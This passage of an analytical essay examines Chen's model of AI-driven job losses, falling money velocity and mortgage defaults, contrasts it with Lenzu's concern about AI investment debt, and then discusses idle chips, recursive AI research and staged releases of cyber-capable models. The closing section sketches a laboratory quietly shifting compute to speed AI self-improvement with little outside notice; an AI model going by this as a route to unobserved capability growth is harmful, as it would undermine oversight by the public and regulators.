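- If capability grows faster than the threshold, lost wages and further automation reinforce each other, and labour's share heads towards zero unless the government steps in.

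A falling labour share would also reduce the velocity of money (V in the equation of exchange). Chen calls the resulting gap between what the economy produces and what workers earn "ghost GDP". In Chen's model, velocity is proportional to the fraction of income that people spend, with workers spending 85 per cent of their income and owners of capital 15 per cent. When labour receives 56 per cent of income, that fraction is 0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44 = 0.54. If labour's share falls to 40 per cent, the fraction is 0.43, so velocity drops by about a fifth. If owners of capital spent 35 per cent of their income, which is within the range of estimates Chen cites, velocity would drop by only about an eighth.

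The formula for the threshold raises doubts about the explosive case. Without new tasks for people, it is

threshold = (1 − βc) / (βc) × f′

β is how strongly firms automate in response to weak demand, c is the fraction of labour income that people spend, and f′ is how strongly AI's progress displaces workers. With Chen's values of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.15, the threshold is about 44 per cent growth in capability a year, and new tasks raise it further. Yet Chen describes a scenario with 40 per cent growth, below this threshold, as explosive. In the printed proof, stronger displacement also makes labour's share more stable, which contradicts the explanation beside it. Chen estimates that firms would eventually hand over about half of all tasks to AI, but the equation in which labour's share falls towards zero doesn't include this ceiling.

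The basic mechanism could still operate in a milder form. Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different parameter values. In the median case, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 per cent of cases demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. That 14 per cent depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose and isn't an estimate of the chance of a crisis.

The danger would be greater if the losses fell on people with high incomes. The top fifth of American earners account for roughly 59 per cent of consumer spending, and many do office work that AI could take over. They also have large mortgages. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times the payments due has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a year. A permanent 20 per cent pay cut raises that chance to 18 per cent, and a 30 per cent cut raises it to 40 per cent. This could threaten the banking system only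 if many borrowers suffered such losses at the same time and were unable to renegotiate their loans.

### Jobs and spending so far

Chen compared 22 broad occupational groups in the United States. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in the groups more exposed to AI, but employment did not grow significantly more slowly. Wage growth in those groups had already lagged between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT. Once Chen subtracts the earlier trend, the remaining difference is too uncertain to attribute to AI. The data also end before AI agents could do long tasks.

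A later survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Neither source shows that the spiral is under way, but both could miss its early stages, because a firm can stop hiring without laying anyone off, and a few large employers can matter more than many small ones.

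The long decline in the velocity of money is weak evidence too. In the United States it fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, but most of that period came before firms had useful AI. Velocity also falls when people hold more money, as they did in Europe during the Second World War.

Chen probably overestimates how quickly firms will adopt AI. At the speed Chen assumes, adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual level in 2.2 years. The Census figures quoted earlier rose from 18 to 22 per cent of firms in eight months. They fit a curve about a fifth as steep, on which the same change would take 11 years. The comparison is rough because the Census counts firms and Chen counts tasks. Slower adoption would leave more time for people to retrain and for new kinds of work to appear.

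In Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu describes a nearly opposite short-run problem. AI is raising demand now because companies are buying chips, electricity and specialised labour before the technology has made the rest of the economy much more productive. The largest AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, and memory chips have become much more expensive. Lenzu agrees that consumption could be weak later if displaced workers spend less and the workers who gain save more of their pay.

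The two accounts also differ on what might cause a financial crisis. In Chen's model, a crisis comes from AI working so well that people lose their incomes. Lenzu is more concerned that AI might not pay off in time. In late 2025 the largest technology firms began investing more than they earned from operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt. Many of the same insurers and pension funds hold that debt in several forms, so disappointment about AI could hurt them all at once. Events so far support Lenzu's account more, because the borrowing and higher chip prices are already visible, while large losses of labour income are not.

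### What an idle stock adds

Idle chips are most dangerous when AI can do much of the research that produces better AI. In Forethought's formula, the maximum speed of research rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments. If a laboratory quadrupled that compute by moving chips from customers to research, the maximum speed at a ρ of −0.4 would rise from 5.7 to 23 times today's. The laboratory could move the chips within days, and people outside might notice only that its service had become slower.

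Spare chips also provide Burtsev's headroom. If a laboratory made a new software discovery after a long pause in training, it would already have the machines to run it. In the basic model, extra chips make each round faster but don't change the gain, so a loop with a gain below the threshold of 1 would stay below it. But Burtsev notes that compute can also raise the gain, for instance by letting a laboratory test more of its AIs' ideas. Using the spare chips could then raise a loop's gain from just below 1 to above it.

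In cybersecurity, the effect of withholding an ability depends on who can use it in the meantime. If the length of attacks that AI can carry out doubles every four months, a developer that releases a year of progress at once makes attacks eight times as long possible in a day. Defenders without earlier access would face the whole increase at once. If they had spent the year using the model to repair their systems, the same release might do less harm than a gradual one. Capability also sits idle when defenders neglect abilities they already have, which helps attackers. For example, a company that never uses AI to check its own software leaves flaws that an attacker could find with AI.

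Unused AI abilities matter more for jobs than unused chips do. The longer firms take to adopt what models can already do, the more work AI could take over quickly once somebody produces a tool that makes adoption easy. Retraining and the creation of new kinds of work would not speed up to match. Idle chips could instead cause the financial trouble Lenzu describes, because companies have borrowed to buy them and need paying customers to repay the loans.
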